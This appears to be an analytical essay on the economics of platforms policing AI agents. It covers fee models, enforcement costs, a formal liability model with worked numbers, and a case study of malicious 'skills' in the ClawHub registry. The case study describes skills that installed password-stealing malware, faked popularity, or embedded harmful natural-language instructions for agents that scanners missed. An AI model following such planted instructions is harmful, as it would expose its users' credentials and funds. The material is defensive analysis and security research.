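# Why platforms that earn fees on volume do or do not police AI agents

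## How agent platforms earn money and what policing costs them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts "copilots", language models that produce content on request, with "autopilots", which plan a task and carry it out. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early autopilot that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. Kolt also considers a harder task, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might do that by finding good products, or by using fake reviews and selling goods that never ship.

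Many agents reach their users through an agent platform, which is any business that hosts, lists, connects or powers agents that other people make or run. Most platforms charge a volume-based fee, which rises with use or sales and does not depend on whether the result was good. A platform that charges this way earns as much from a dishonest agent as from an honest one for as long as the agent stays. Enforcement, which means screening, monitoring, investigating, penalising and removing participants who break the rules, costs money and reduces the volume on which the platform earns. This raises the questions of when a platform gains from enforcement and what makes it enforce its rules when it does not gain.

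### What platforms charge

Marketplaces and registries list agents, or the tools that agents call on, for others to use. Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, runs one called AWS Marketplace. It takes 3% of the price of software that customers use as an online service and 20% of the price of software packaged as a server image or container. The rates are lower on large private deals, falling to 1.5% at $10 million and above. AI agents have no separate rate, so the fee depends on how the seller delivers the agent. On a $1,000 public sale, AWS earns $30 if the agent is an online service and $200 if it is a server image or container. AWS (2025) also lets sellers of some agent products charge by usage, in which case its fee income grows with each call. AWS charges no fee on free and open-source software, so it earns nothing to cover any staff time spent reviewing a free tool.

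Other sites let agents sell work or buy things. In June 2026 the crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents take paid jobs from people and from one another (The Block, *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid*, 2026). An OKX representative compared it to Upwork, the marketplace for freelance work. Upwork now admits agents too. In August it launched a connection that lets a client's agent post a job, shortlist freelancers and draft an offer, and lets a freelancer's agent submit finished work (Upwork, 2026). Agents had already been using the site uninvited, though only in "small volume", according to the company's chief executive in Semafor's *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*.

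On its basic plan, Upwork charges the client up to 7.99% of every payment and keeps that fee even if the client later gets the payment back. The freelancer pays a fee of between 0% and 15%, which Upwork returns on any money refunded to the client. Upwork also charges the client for opening each contract, and the client does not recover that charge even by winning a dispute, according to Upwork's *Contract Initiation Fee*. Before that charge, a $1,000 job with a 10% freelancer fee and the full client fee earns Upwork $179.90 if the work is good and $79.90 if the client gets a full refund, so Upwork loses more than half of its income from the contract but not all of it.

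Fees on purchases inside a chatbot have not lasted as long. Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* reported that OpenAI had confirmed a 4% charge to merchants on the shopping platform Shopify whose customers checked out inside its chatbot. OpenAI removed that checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

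API providers sell the use of the model on which an agent runs. A developer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider charges by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 therefore costs its operator $24, whether it fixes a payroll program or writes phishing emails that get past the provider's safeguards.

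### Paying for results

The alternative is an outcome-based fee, which the customer owes only when the product achieves a defined result. Fin, an agent that answers customer-service queries for businesses, charges this way. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome, with at most one charge per conversation and none when Fin simply passes the conversation to a human. Fin's maker, Intercom, loses income on each failure, so unlike a company selling tokens, it has that reason to look for bad answers.

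The definition of an outcome then matters a lot. When Fin launched in 2023, Intercom charged only if a customer confirmed that the answer had resolved the issue, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Now it also charges if the customer asks for no further help after Fin's last answer. This appears to include customers who give up in frustration, so the business using Fin would pay $0.99 for them too.

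The business that buys an agent can read the transcripts, complain and cancel, but outsiders have no say in what counts as a billable outcome. A sales agent's maker might, for example, earn a fee for every meeting the agent books. If the agent books twenty meetings by sending ten thousand people unwanted messages, the maker collects twenty fees, and the bill does not account for the other 9,980 recipients. Outcome pricing could leave those recipients worse off than a flat fee would, because the maker earns more from an agent that pushes harder.

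Someone also has to decide whether the result occurred. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for jobs between agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The client's money sits in escrow until an evaluator rules on the work. If the evaluator approves, the provider receives the money minus an optional platform fee. If the evaluator rejects the work, the client gets the money back. A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* warned that paying evaluators only when they approve gives them a financial reason to approve. The remedy under discussion was to charge for rejections as well, which makes evaluators more honest by returning to a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

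### Who bears the harm

The victims of a misbehaving agent fall into four classes, and a platform has very different reasons to care about each.

- **The platform.** An operator pays for tokens with a stolen card, or an agent floods a site with junk listings.
- **The paying customer.** The agent buys the wrong thing, leaks the customer's files or bills for work it did not do.
- **The other party to a deal.** A client's agent cheats a freelancer, or a seller's agent cheats a buyer. This party can lose even when nobody breaks a rule: Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users.
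- **A third party.** This is someone who never dealt with the platform, such as the target of a phishing email or the owner of a hacked server.

Third-party harm falls on people who are not customers of the platform and so cannot punish it by leaving. It can also be spread across many people. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading, and warn that a similar failure among AI agents could spread into the wider economy. Whether the other party to a deal is a customer depends on the platform. A freelancer on Upwork pays fees there and can stop, but a shop that receives a fraudulent order from an agent has no account to close with the company that supplied the agent's model.

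### What enforcement costs

The other tools are of little use without identity checks, because a banned operator can return under a new name. Upwork routes every agent's connection through an authenticated account, and OKX gives each agent a single identity that accumulates reputation across all its jobs. These checks also make joining harder, so some honest newcomers will prefer a site with fewer of them.

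Some pre-listing checks are cheap and others are very expensive. AWS scans server images for known, unpatched security flaws before sellers can publish the images, and in April 2026 it added security requirements for online services in areas such as data protection and incident response. A scan for known flaws catches careless programming but will probably miss an agent built to cheat. The job site Agentalent tests behaviour instead. Its guide *For builders* describes an entry test in which an agent loses its badge if it leaks data, hands over credentials or is talked out of its rules, whatever it scored on the other tasks. But an operator can change the agent's model or instructions the day after it passes.

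Human reviewers could look more closely, but their time is expensive relative to the fees most listings generate. If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $20, a platform charging a 3% fee needs $667 in sales from a listing to cover one review. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 96,056 agent services with measured usage in the 30 days to 2 December 2026 and valued their calls at $74,931, or about $0.78 per service. A 3% fee on that total would raise about $2,250 a month. The valuation multiplies calls by list prices, so actual receipts may differ, but even if it were a hundred times too low, the fee would average only $2.34 per service. Platforms with sales this low can afford little more than automated checks unless another line of business pays for reviewers.

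A platform can save on staff by leaving the work to sellers. IBM's agreement for its agent catalogue makes the vendor responsible for supporting its own agent, and IBM directs customers who report a problem to the vendor. This arrangement is ordinary for software, but it means that IBM, which is best placed to spot a pattern of complaints, passes them to the vendor, which has the most reason to hide it.

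Monitoring continues after the agent is in use. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It also automatically sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. Both measures burden legitimate customers. Some want providers to keep none of their data, and Anthropic is preparing a version of its monitoring that runs on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Biologists and security teams whose work triggers the safeguards can apply for adjusted versions, and the company has revised its biology safeguards to produce substantially fewer false alarms. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work as well on AI agents as on people, because agents make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

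When a platform suspends an account, it loses the fees that account would have paid, and it sometimes removes honest users by mistake. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 agents are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It removes 900 harmful agents and 1,980 harmless ones. The platform can have a person review flagged cases before acting, but then it must pay reviewers, and either victims or honest operators must wait for a decision. Public figures on reviewers' hours, delays and wrongful suspensions are scarce, so outsiders can seldom tell how a given company makes this trade-off.

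A platform may also exclude agents to serve its own interests. In March 2026 a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, which had been logging into Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the case had gone to an appeals court by June, and lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz noted that letting a platform veto agents could restrict consumers' choice while protecting the platform's advertising revenue. The number of agents a platform blocks is therefore weak evidence that it protects anyone.

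Withholding payment affects a cheat most directly, because a cheat does the work for the money. OKX uses escrow for complex jobs and instant payment for standardised ones. Escrow makes honest sellers wait for their money, and someone has to pay a judge to evaluate the work. The forum discussion of *ERC-8183* includes a sample calculation in which the evaluator's share of a 0.5% fee on a $5 job is two cents. That is about what it costs to record the verdict on the blockchain, which leaves nothing to pay for reviewing the work. The judge must also be independent. Virtuals, an agent-commerce network, runs a $1 million monthly incentive programme for agents that earn revenue. Forkast argues that the programme makes it profitable to simulate sales, and that checking breaks down if evaluators have the same incentives as the agents they check. Escrow does not work when an agent must handle the customer's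 money before anyone can verify the result, as in currency trading. For those jobs, researchers whose proposal was covered by Fortune (2026) want underwriting, similar to the role of clearinghouses that stand between traders in derivatives markets.

### Who is legally responsible

Both US and EU law seek to hold a person or company responsible for an agent's conduct, but as of late 2026 it is not settled which one. According to the analysis that PYMNTS summarised in June, US courts will probably ask whether the business that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. Vendors may also be liable. One court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of HR software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging defective design or negligence. Vendors and deployers can divide liability between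 themselves by contract, but their contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI itself caused the harm. The EU's AI Act assigns accountability to specific actors in the supply chain however autonomous the system was. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. These laws and cases most clearly target the companies that build and deploy agents. The liability of a marketplace that only listed someone else's agent is much less certain.

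### Why a platform might police anyway

Platforms most like to say that they police agents to protect their reputation. Buyers avoid a market they know is full of cheats, so a platform that wants their fees next year should remove the cheats now. This reasoning depends on victims being able to tell what happened to them, trace it to the platform and warn others. Marketplaces for agents and their tools are a direct test of it, and stock exchanges, which relied for generations on their reputation for fair dealing, are an older one.

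Customers may also leave a poorly policed platform. This puts pressure on the platform only if they have an alternative and are the customers whose money it wants. On Meta's social networks, advertisers provide the revenue while users are the ones defrauded, so scam advertising is a hard case for the claim that the risk of losing customers makes platforms police themselves.

Platform liability is a legal duty on the platform to pay for some or all of the harm its users do. It works even when the victim is a stranger. It matters most when the wrongdoer is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay, impossible to identify or beyond the reach of a court. An anonymous operator with a few dollars in a crypto wallet is all three. Some of the best evidence on whether such a duty changes behaviour comes from what happened to payment fraud once banks had to repay the victims.

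Fear of regulation can lead an industry to police itself even with no law in force, if the industry believes this will keep a stricter regulator away. The threat has to be credible, and someone has to check that the policing is real, because an industry that only wants to avoid a law needs only enough enforcement to look responsible. The nuclear power and chemical industries both have decades of experience with policing themselves to avoid stricter regulation.

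## When removing a harmful seller pays: a model

Whether a platform gains by removing a harmful seller depends on how much the seller pays in fees and how much the platform would otherwise owe the seller's victims. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) formally models this comparison. Its examples are social networks and online shops, but the platform in the model, like many agent platforms, charges a volume-based fee and deals with sellers who may be judgment-proof.

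In the model, a platform connects users with sellers, some of which are harmful. A harmful seller gains more from each interaction than a safe one, perhaps because it skips costly precautions. It is also more likely to hurt someone, and the expected harm is larger than its gain. Sellers know which type they are, but the platform does not. The platform charges every seller the same fee per interaction and lets users join free. It can also spend money on audits to find and block harmful sellers, and each additional seller it catches costs more than the last. When someone is hurt, a court may order the seller, the platform or both to pay.

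### The fee and the liability

In the simplest case, sellers cannot pay any damages and the victims are bystanders, who have no chance to refuse a deal with a harmful seller. Hua and Spier had in mind members of a social network, who see whatever advertisements it shows them, but the results are the same if the victims have never used the platform.

Let *p* be the fee and *L* the amount the platform must pay each time harm occurs. A harmful seller causes harm with probability *q* and a safe one with a smaller probability *r*. If a share *s* of sellers is harmful, and audits catch a fraction *e* of those at a cost of *c*(*e*) per seller, the platform's average profit per seller is:

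*s*(1 − *e*)(*p* − *qL*) + (1 − *s*)(*p* − *rL*) − *c*(*e*)

When the platform removes a harmful seller, it gives up the fee *p* and avoids an expected liability of *qL*. Auditing can therefore pay only if *qL* is greater than *p*. Hua and Spier assume that the first few catches cost almost nothing, so in their model the platform audits whenever this condition holds. A real detection system has fixed costs, so the liability would have to exceed the fee by some margin.

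The fee here means everything the platform earns from the seller, minus the cost of serving it. This is much less than the listed price for a company that spends heavily on computing to answer each request. It can also be more than the seller pays. For example, Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, note that bad actors on social networks raise advertising income indirectly, by posting things that hold other users' attention.

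A platform with no liability would not remove harmful sellers even if audits were free, because it would lose their fees and save nothing. Many US platforms have been close to this position. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from liability for what their users post, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not the seller of goods that other merchants sold on its site. California courts have since ruled the other way, and in 2021 one held Amazon liable for a hoverboard that an overseas merchant had shipped directly to the buyer.

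### A worked example

Suppose one seller in ten is harmful and the fee is $10. A harmful seller gains $15 from taking part, before the fee. It causes harm of $200 with probability 0.2, so its expected harm is $40. Hua and Spier count everyone's gains and losses equally, including the harmful seller's. Removing that seller spares victims $40 on average but loses the $15 gain, so society is $25 better off.

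With no liability, the platform loses its $10 fee on each removal. If it must pay for all of the harm, each removal saves it an expected $40 and loses the $10 fee, so it gains $30. That is $5 more than society gains, which gives the platform a reason to audit too much. The extra $5 is the profit the harmful seller would have kept after paying the fee, which the platform has no reason to consider. The platform's gain equals society's when 0.2*L* − 10 = 25, where *L* is its liability per harm, so *L* is $175. Hua and Spier's general formula gives the same answer if a safe seller gains $10 from taking part. The platform charges $10 because safe sellers would leave if it charged any more.

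Hua and Spier do not specify what audits cost. The table below assumes 1,000 sellers, 100 of them harmful, and an audit cost of 2.5*e*² dollars per seller.

| Platform pays per harm | Platform's gain per removal, before audit costs | Harmful sellers removed | Total audit cost | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$10 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 | $10 | 20 | $100 | $400 |
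| $175 | $25 | 50 | $625 | $625 |
| $200 | $30 | 60 | $900 | $600 |

Liability of $50 or less achieves nothing, because the expected payment does not exceed the fee. Full liability yields $25 less than the best result, while no liability forgoes the whole $625. With these numbers, a court unsure of the right amount would do much better to set liability slightly too high than to impose none.

The argument for stopping at $175 also depends on treating the harmful seller's profit as a benefit to society. This is reasonable for a company that sells a cheap but risky tool, but odd for a thief. A regulator who gave no weight to a thief's profit would value each removal at $30, and full liability would be exactly right.

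The model makes removal look more expensive than it often is, because it assumes that nobody replaces a blocked seller and the platform loses the fee. In his 2023 discussion of an earlier draft, the economist Marc Rysman pointed out that screening would be more efficient and more profitable if users dealt with a safe seller instead. The platform in the example would then collect its $10 whether or not it blocked the harmful seller. Without liability, it would still have no reason to pay for audits, but a small liability might be enough to make it start.

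### When a higher fee keeps harmful sellers out

In the example, raising the fee would drive away the wrong sellers, so it can't serve as a cheaper substitute for auditing. At a fee of $12, the safe sellers would leave because they gain only $10, and the harmful ones would stay.

This changes if sellers can pay for some of the harm, because those payments fall mostly on the sellers who cause harm most often. Suppose that a safe seller causes harm with probability 0.01 and that any seller can pay $50 of each $200 loss. A harmful seller then expects to pay $10 in damages and a safe seller 50 cents, so taking part is worth $5 to the harmful seller and $9.50 to the safe one. A fee of $9.50 therefore keeps every safe seller and removes every harmful one, without the platform having to audit anyone.

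A fee can exclude harmful sellers and keep safe ones once sellers pay more than (15 − 10) ÷ (0.2 − 0.01), or about $26 per harm. But the platform may still prefer to keep both. If sellers pay $30 per harm, a harmful seller will accept a fee of up to $9 and a safe one up to $9.70. The platform can charge $9, keep all 1,000 sellers and earn $9,000, or charge $9.70, keep only the 900 safe ones and earn $8,730. With no liability of its own, it will choose the lower fee. If it is liable for more than about $13.50 per harm, it will choose the higher one. Once sellers pay more than about $31 per harm, the platform will exclude the harmful ones even without liability. This $31 threshold tends to be higher where harmful sellers are more common, because excluding them loses the platform more business.

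Many operators of AI agents could not pay even $26 of a $200 loss. For such sellers, Hua and Spier consider an application fee that the platform keeps even if it later blocks the seller. Suppose the platform charges $10 to join and nothing per interaction. A safe seller still breaks even. A harmful seller pays $10 for a chance at $15, and loses that chance if an audit catches it. If audits catch more than a third of harmful sellers, none of them will find it worthwhile to apply. At the audit costs assumed above, society's net gain would be about $2,200, compared with $625 from auditing alone. But a platform with no liability would not adopt this scheme, because it would have to pay for the audits and would lose the fees from 100 harmful sellers.

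### When the victims are customers

Buyers in an online shop can refuse a deal. If they expect some sellers to be harmful, they offer lower prices, so sellers cannot afford to pay the platform as much.

Suppose that buyers bear all of the harm, know how thoroughly the platform audits and take the whole risk into account. If the platform does not audit, the expected harm per deal is $5.80, and the highest fee that safe sellers will accept falls from $10 to $4.20. If the platform could remove every harmful seller, the expected harm would fall to $2 and the fee could rise to $8. Its income would rise from $4,200 on 1,000 sellers to $7,200 on 900, or by $30 for each harmful seller removed. A removal was worth the same $30 to the fully liable platform in the bystander case. Here the platform has no legal liability, and adding some would not change how much it audits. Hua and Spier conclude that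 platform liability is unnecessary in these circumstances, and that the platform will audit slightly too much on its own.

This reasoning underlies the claim that platforms police themselves to protect their reputations. It depends on two conditions that often fail. One is that buyers take the harm into account. They may underestimate the risk, or some of the harm may fall on other people, such as neighbours when a faulty battery starts a fire. In the example, each percentage point of the harm that buyers ignore reduces the value of a removal by 40 cents. If buyers consider less than 87.5% of the harm, the platform has too little reason to audit, and if they consider a quarter or less, it stops auditing altogether.

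Buyers also must be able to see the platform's effort. Otherwise, a platform that removes a harmful seller loses a $4.20 fee and cannot charge the other sellers a higher one, because buyers do not know the shop has become safer. The platform therefore does not audit. Buyers expect this and keep their offers low, and the platform earns less than it would if it could prove it was auditing. Hua and Spier find that liability is useful in this case even when buyers understand the risks perfectly. With the audit costs assumed above, the best liability is about $172 per harm, close to the $175 for bystanders.

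Competition can help customers too. Hua and Spier also model two rival platforms whose users can see how safe each one is, and find that competition increases auditing, sometimes beyond the point where it is worth the cost. It does not help a stranger who uses neither platform.

### Over-removal

According to Spier and Van Loo, courts and legislatures shielded platforms from liability partly because they feared it would hold back innovation, growth and access for users. For example, a liable platform might block honest sellers whenever it had the slightest doubt about them.

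Hua and Spier consider audits that block some safe sellers by mistake. The platform loses fees on those sellers too, so mistakes give it less reason to audit, and the best level of liability goes up. If a safe seller is a tenth as likely to be blocked as a harmful one, the best liability in the example rises from $175 to about $176. But safe sellers outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so if a safe seller is more than about 35% as likely to be blocked as a harmful one, it is best not to audit at all.

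The reply is weaker than it looks because it depends on the platform's fee taking the safe seller's whole gain. Suppose safe sellers gained $30 and still paid only $10. Blocking one would cost society $28, the $30 gain minus the $2 of harm a safe seller is expected to cause. A fully liable platform would lose only $8, so it would be far too willing to block. Honest developers presumably keep a good part of what they earn through agent platforms, which makes over-removal a more serious risk than the model implies.

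Liability could also force a platform to close. In the example, full liability cuts the platform's profit from $10,000 to $5,100, and $1,800 of the liability payments are for accidents that safe sellers cause. Hua and Spier assume that the platform stays profitable throughout, but a marketplace with thin margins might not.

### Higher commissions

Holding a platform liable does not always raise the fee it charges safe sellers. In Hua and Spier's bystander case, the fee stays the same when sellers cannot pay anything for the harm they cause, because it is already as high as safe sellers will accept. When sellers can pay $30 per harm, the fee rises from $9 to $9.70, and the increase keeps harmful sellers out.

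In a richer model, commissions could rise, fall or stay the same. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) studies a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales from innovators and from imitators, some of whom infringe the innovators' intellectual property. The paper treats liability as a rule that makes the platform screen more carefully. The commission falls if the extra screening makes sales more sensitive to the commission, and rises if it makes them less sensitive.

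Jeon and colleagues find a more worrying effect on innovation. Removing imitators protects innovators from competition, but it also leaves buyers without cheaper alternatives. If enough buyers leave, innovators can earn less and develop fewer products, which makes everyone worse off, including the platform. This result applies to imitations that don't harm buyers, so it is a good reason to be cautious about making an agent marketplace liable for copycat tools, but a much weaker reason to be cautious about liability for tools that steal passwords.

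### Strict liability or negligence

Liability in the example is strict, so the platform pays whenever harm occurs, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had failed to meet a required standard of care. A court could, for instance, require audits that catch half of all harmful sellers and excuse any platform that ran them.

Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that strict liability and negligence can both produce the right level of precaution but affect the number of consumers differently. Negligence attracts more consumers when they pay for the service and the victims are bystanders, while strict liability attracts more when the service is free and the victims are the consumers themselves. Jeon and colleagues compare the two rules for intellectual property and find that negligence tends to do better when innovators would struggle to prove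 that an infringing product had harmed them.

Negligence requires someone outside the platform to know how much auditing is enough and to check that it took place. It also gives the platform no reason to do more. Once the platform has met the standard, each remaining harmful seller is again worth $10 to it, and a better detector would only reduce its income. Strict liability rewards the platform for improving its methods, which matters when the technology changes quickly and the platform knows more about it than any regulator. Hua and Spier make this argument for liability over uniform safety standards. But under strict liability, a court would still need to know what harmful sellers gain in order to choose $175 instead of $200.

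### Whether liability works in practice

All of this is theory, and the evidence that liability makes products safer is thin. Spier and Van Loo acknowledge that George Priest's well-known study of many industries found no connection between the growth of product liability lawsuits and accident rates. Smaller studies of private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines also found no clear effect. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that market pressure and regulators already give manufacturers of widely sold products enough reason to make them safe, and platforms have quoted their article in court.

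Spier and Van Loo answer that this argument suits mature industries with well-informed buyers, and that market pressure does not protect bystanders. This is a fair reply to the theory, but the evidence is still missing. UK banks' repayment of fraud victims is a closer test than aircraft or vaccines.

### How well the model fits AI agents

The assumption that sellers cannot pay fits anonymous operators of AI agents well. But victims can sue an established software company that sells an agent, so for companies like that the seller's own liability may be enough.

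The model fits less well when a blocked operator can return under a new name, because Hua and Spier treat a block as final. Jeon and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which a new imitator replaces each one the platform removes, until one gets through and stays. Suppose that each arrival has a 50% chance of removal and that each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Screening that would keep half of all product categories free of imitators in a single round then keeps them free only about 9% of the time, with periods weighted this way. Operators of harmful agents who keep reapplying would eventually get past a one-time entry test in much the same way. An application fee would help because the operator would have to pay it at every attempt.

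Liability also deters a platform only if victims can collect. Someone who receives a phishing email may never learn that an AI agent sent it, let alone which company supplied the model. In the worked example, even full liability gives the platform no reason to audit if only one victim in four recovers the $200, because the expected payment falls to $10, which only equals the fee. The same is true of a small platform that could pay only $50 of each loss before going bankrupt. Hua and Spier note that higher damages may be needed to make suing worthwhile where lawsuits are expensive, but higher damages would not help a victim who does not know whom to sue.

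Another difficulty is that sellers in the main model know whether they are harmful. An AI agent's operator may not know, because the agent can misbehave even if the operator means well. In an extension, Hua and Spier let sellers spend money to reduce their chance of turning out harmful. Sellers who can pay little or nothing in damages do not spend it, even when the platform is liable. Platform liability helps only by leading the platform to catch more harmful sellers afterwards.

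Other assumptions remain untested. There seem to be no good public estimates of what share of agents on any platform is harmful, how much more those agents earn than honest ones, or how the cost of catching them rises with the share caught. The model also assumes the size of each harm is fixed, but an agent that breaks into a hospital's servers could cause losses far larger than its platform could pay.

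## Marketplaces for AI agents and their tools

Outsiders seldom know what share of a platform's listings is harmful. ClawHub is a partial exception, because several teams have searched its catalogue for malware. ClawHub is the public registry of "skills" for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as summarising videos or tracking a share price. The agent follows those instructions using whatever its user has connected it to, which may include email, files and a cryptocurrency wallet.

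### How malicious skills got in

OpenClaw launched on 25 January 2026. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, says he built the first version in about an hour, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*. It soon drew more than two million visitors in one week, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill in OpenClaw's registry. The registry otherwise relied on complaints, and under OpenClaw's early rules it automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it.

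Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. These skills typically included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. About a third of the 341 posed as cryptocurrency tools. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), so a user who chose the most popular skill could get malware.

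Early counts vary a lot. By 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76, but its researchers counted only the cases they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) give later counts that cover a much larger registry.

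| Source | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share fell mainly because the registry grew so much, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, used the registry's own automated verdicts and do not present 206 as an estimate of how many skills are malicious. In the April count, two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills. One of them had 354, the same number that *ASTELD* (2026) attributes to that publisher in the February campaign. More than half of the April total was therefore probably left over from that campaign. By 15 July, only 23 of the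 627 were still identifiable in the registry, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious.

### Screening after the first reports

The February findings prompted OpenClaw to start screening skills. It announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. The registry would block skills that VirusTotal judged malicious, leave suspicious ones available with a warning, and rescan everything daily. OpenClaw admitted that these scans would miss a skill containing harmful instructions to an agent written in ordinary language. It later added ClawScan, an AI reviewer that weighs the results of several scanners. In June OpenClaw announced that these scanners now included NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and what it does.

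OpenClaw at first let a skill go live while the scan was still running. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays hidden until it passes the security checks. OpenClaw can also revoke a publisher's access and ban repeat or severe offenders.

Some malicious skills still got through. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five on ClawHub that the registry had not blocked between February and May. Three delivered malware. A fourth posed as a financial adviser and sent every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that could let its operator sell a token to outsiders at an inflated price. This risked harming third parties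 who might never have heard of ClawHub. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

Better scanners help, but people still have a lot to review. All three of ClawHub's scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 of 67,453 cases, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. SkillSpector alone flagged nearly half the registry, often because a skill had broad powers rather than because it abused them. Zhao and colleagues' scanner picked out 2,473 suspects. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. If ClawHub had deleted every suspect automatically, it would have removed about three unconfirmed skills for each malicious one. At the earlier figure of $20 per half-hour review, checking all the suspects would cost about $49,000, and checking the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious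 would cost about $510,000.

### What a free registry implies

ClawHub collects no fees that could fund such reviews. In January, OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026) described the registry as "a free service", and OpenClaw does not support paid skills or revenue sharing. The registry therefore had no commission to protect when it let malicious skills in. In Hua and Spier's model, a platform with no fee and no liability neither gains nor loses by removing a harmful seller, so even a small audit cost deters it from auditing.

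Rapid growth and a small staff are more likely explanations. The registry nearly quadrupled in about two weeks in February. There seem to be no public figures on how many people reviewed skills, but a project one developer had just launched probably had few reviewers. A new registry also has a reason to keep entry easy, even if it charges nothing, because a large catalogue attracts users. OpenClaw defended the one-week rule as a way to slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors.

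If the registry's main problem was a lack of money and staff, changing how it charges would not have fixed it. Free scanning, shared detection tools or a paid review team would have helped more. A free registry may also be unable to pay damages, so holding it liable could force it to close before it became safer.

Concern for its reputation probably pushed OpenClaw to act. The victims were mostly its own users, who could stop installing skills, and it began screening in the same month that Koi published its audit. But the pressure came only after outsiders counted the malicious skills. Koi launched its own skill-checking tool alongside the audit, and Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's security product to businesses. These companies have a commercial reason to keep checking ClawHub, but also to exaggerate the danger.

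### When a cheat can start again

Sites where agents sell work, such as Upwork, do have fees to lose. Developers have proposed shared tools for such markets. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes x402, launched in May 2025, which lets software pay for services over the web, and ERC-8004, proposed that August, which sets up public registries for agents' identities and reputations.

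Reputation deters cheating only if the cheat cannot easily discard it. Gatta and colleagues model an agent whose reputation has two parts, how good its ratings are and how long a record supports them. Both bring it more business. In each period, the agent can work honestly and choose how much effort to make, or it can steal part of the money that clients have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name. Leaving aside what the agent would earn honestly in that period, cheating pays if:

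money it can steal > future income lost + cost of starting again + any deposit forfeited

Suppose an agent holds $2,000 of clients' money at a time and earns $100 a week. If it is banned for cheating, it can buy a new identity for $5, but it earns nothing during the eight weeks it needs to rebuild its business. The ban costs it $805, so it gains if it steals more than that, or about 40% of the money it holds. If the ban were permanent and the agent would otherwise have worked for two more years, it would lose $10,400, more than it could gain by stealing the full $2,000.

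A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, even as it makes clients feel safer. Suppose clients come to trust the agent with $6,000 at a time, while its earnings rise only to $200 a week. If rebuilding still takes eight weeks, cheating costs it $1,605, so it now gains by stealing more than about 27% of what it holds.

The platform could require a deposit that agents forfeit if they cheat. In the first example, a $500 deposit raises the cost of cheating from $805 to $1,305. But the deposit also ties up honest agents' money. Gatta and colleagues point out that this makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort agents put into it.

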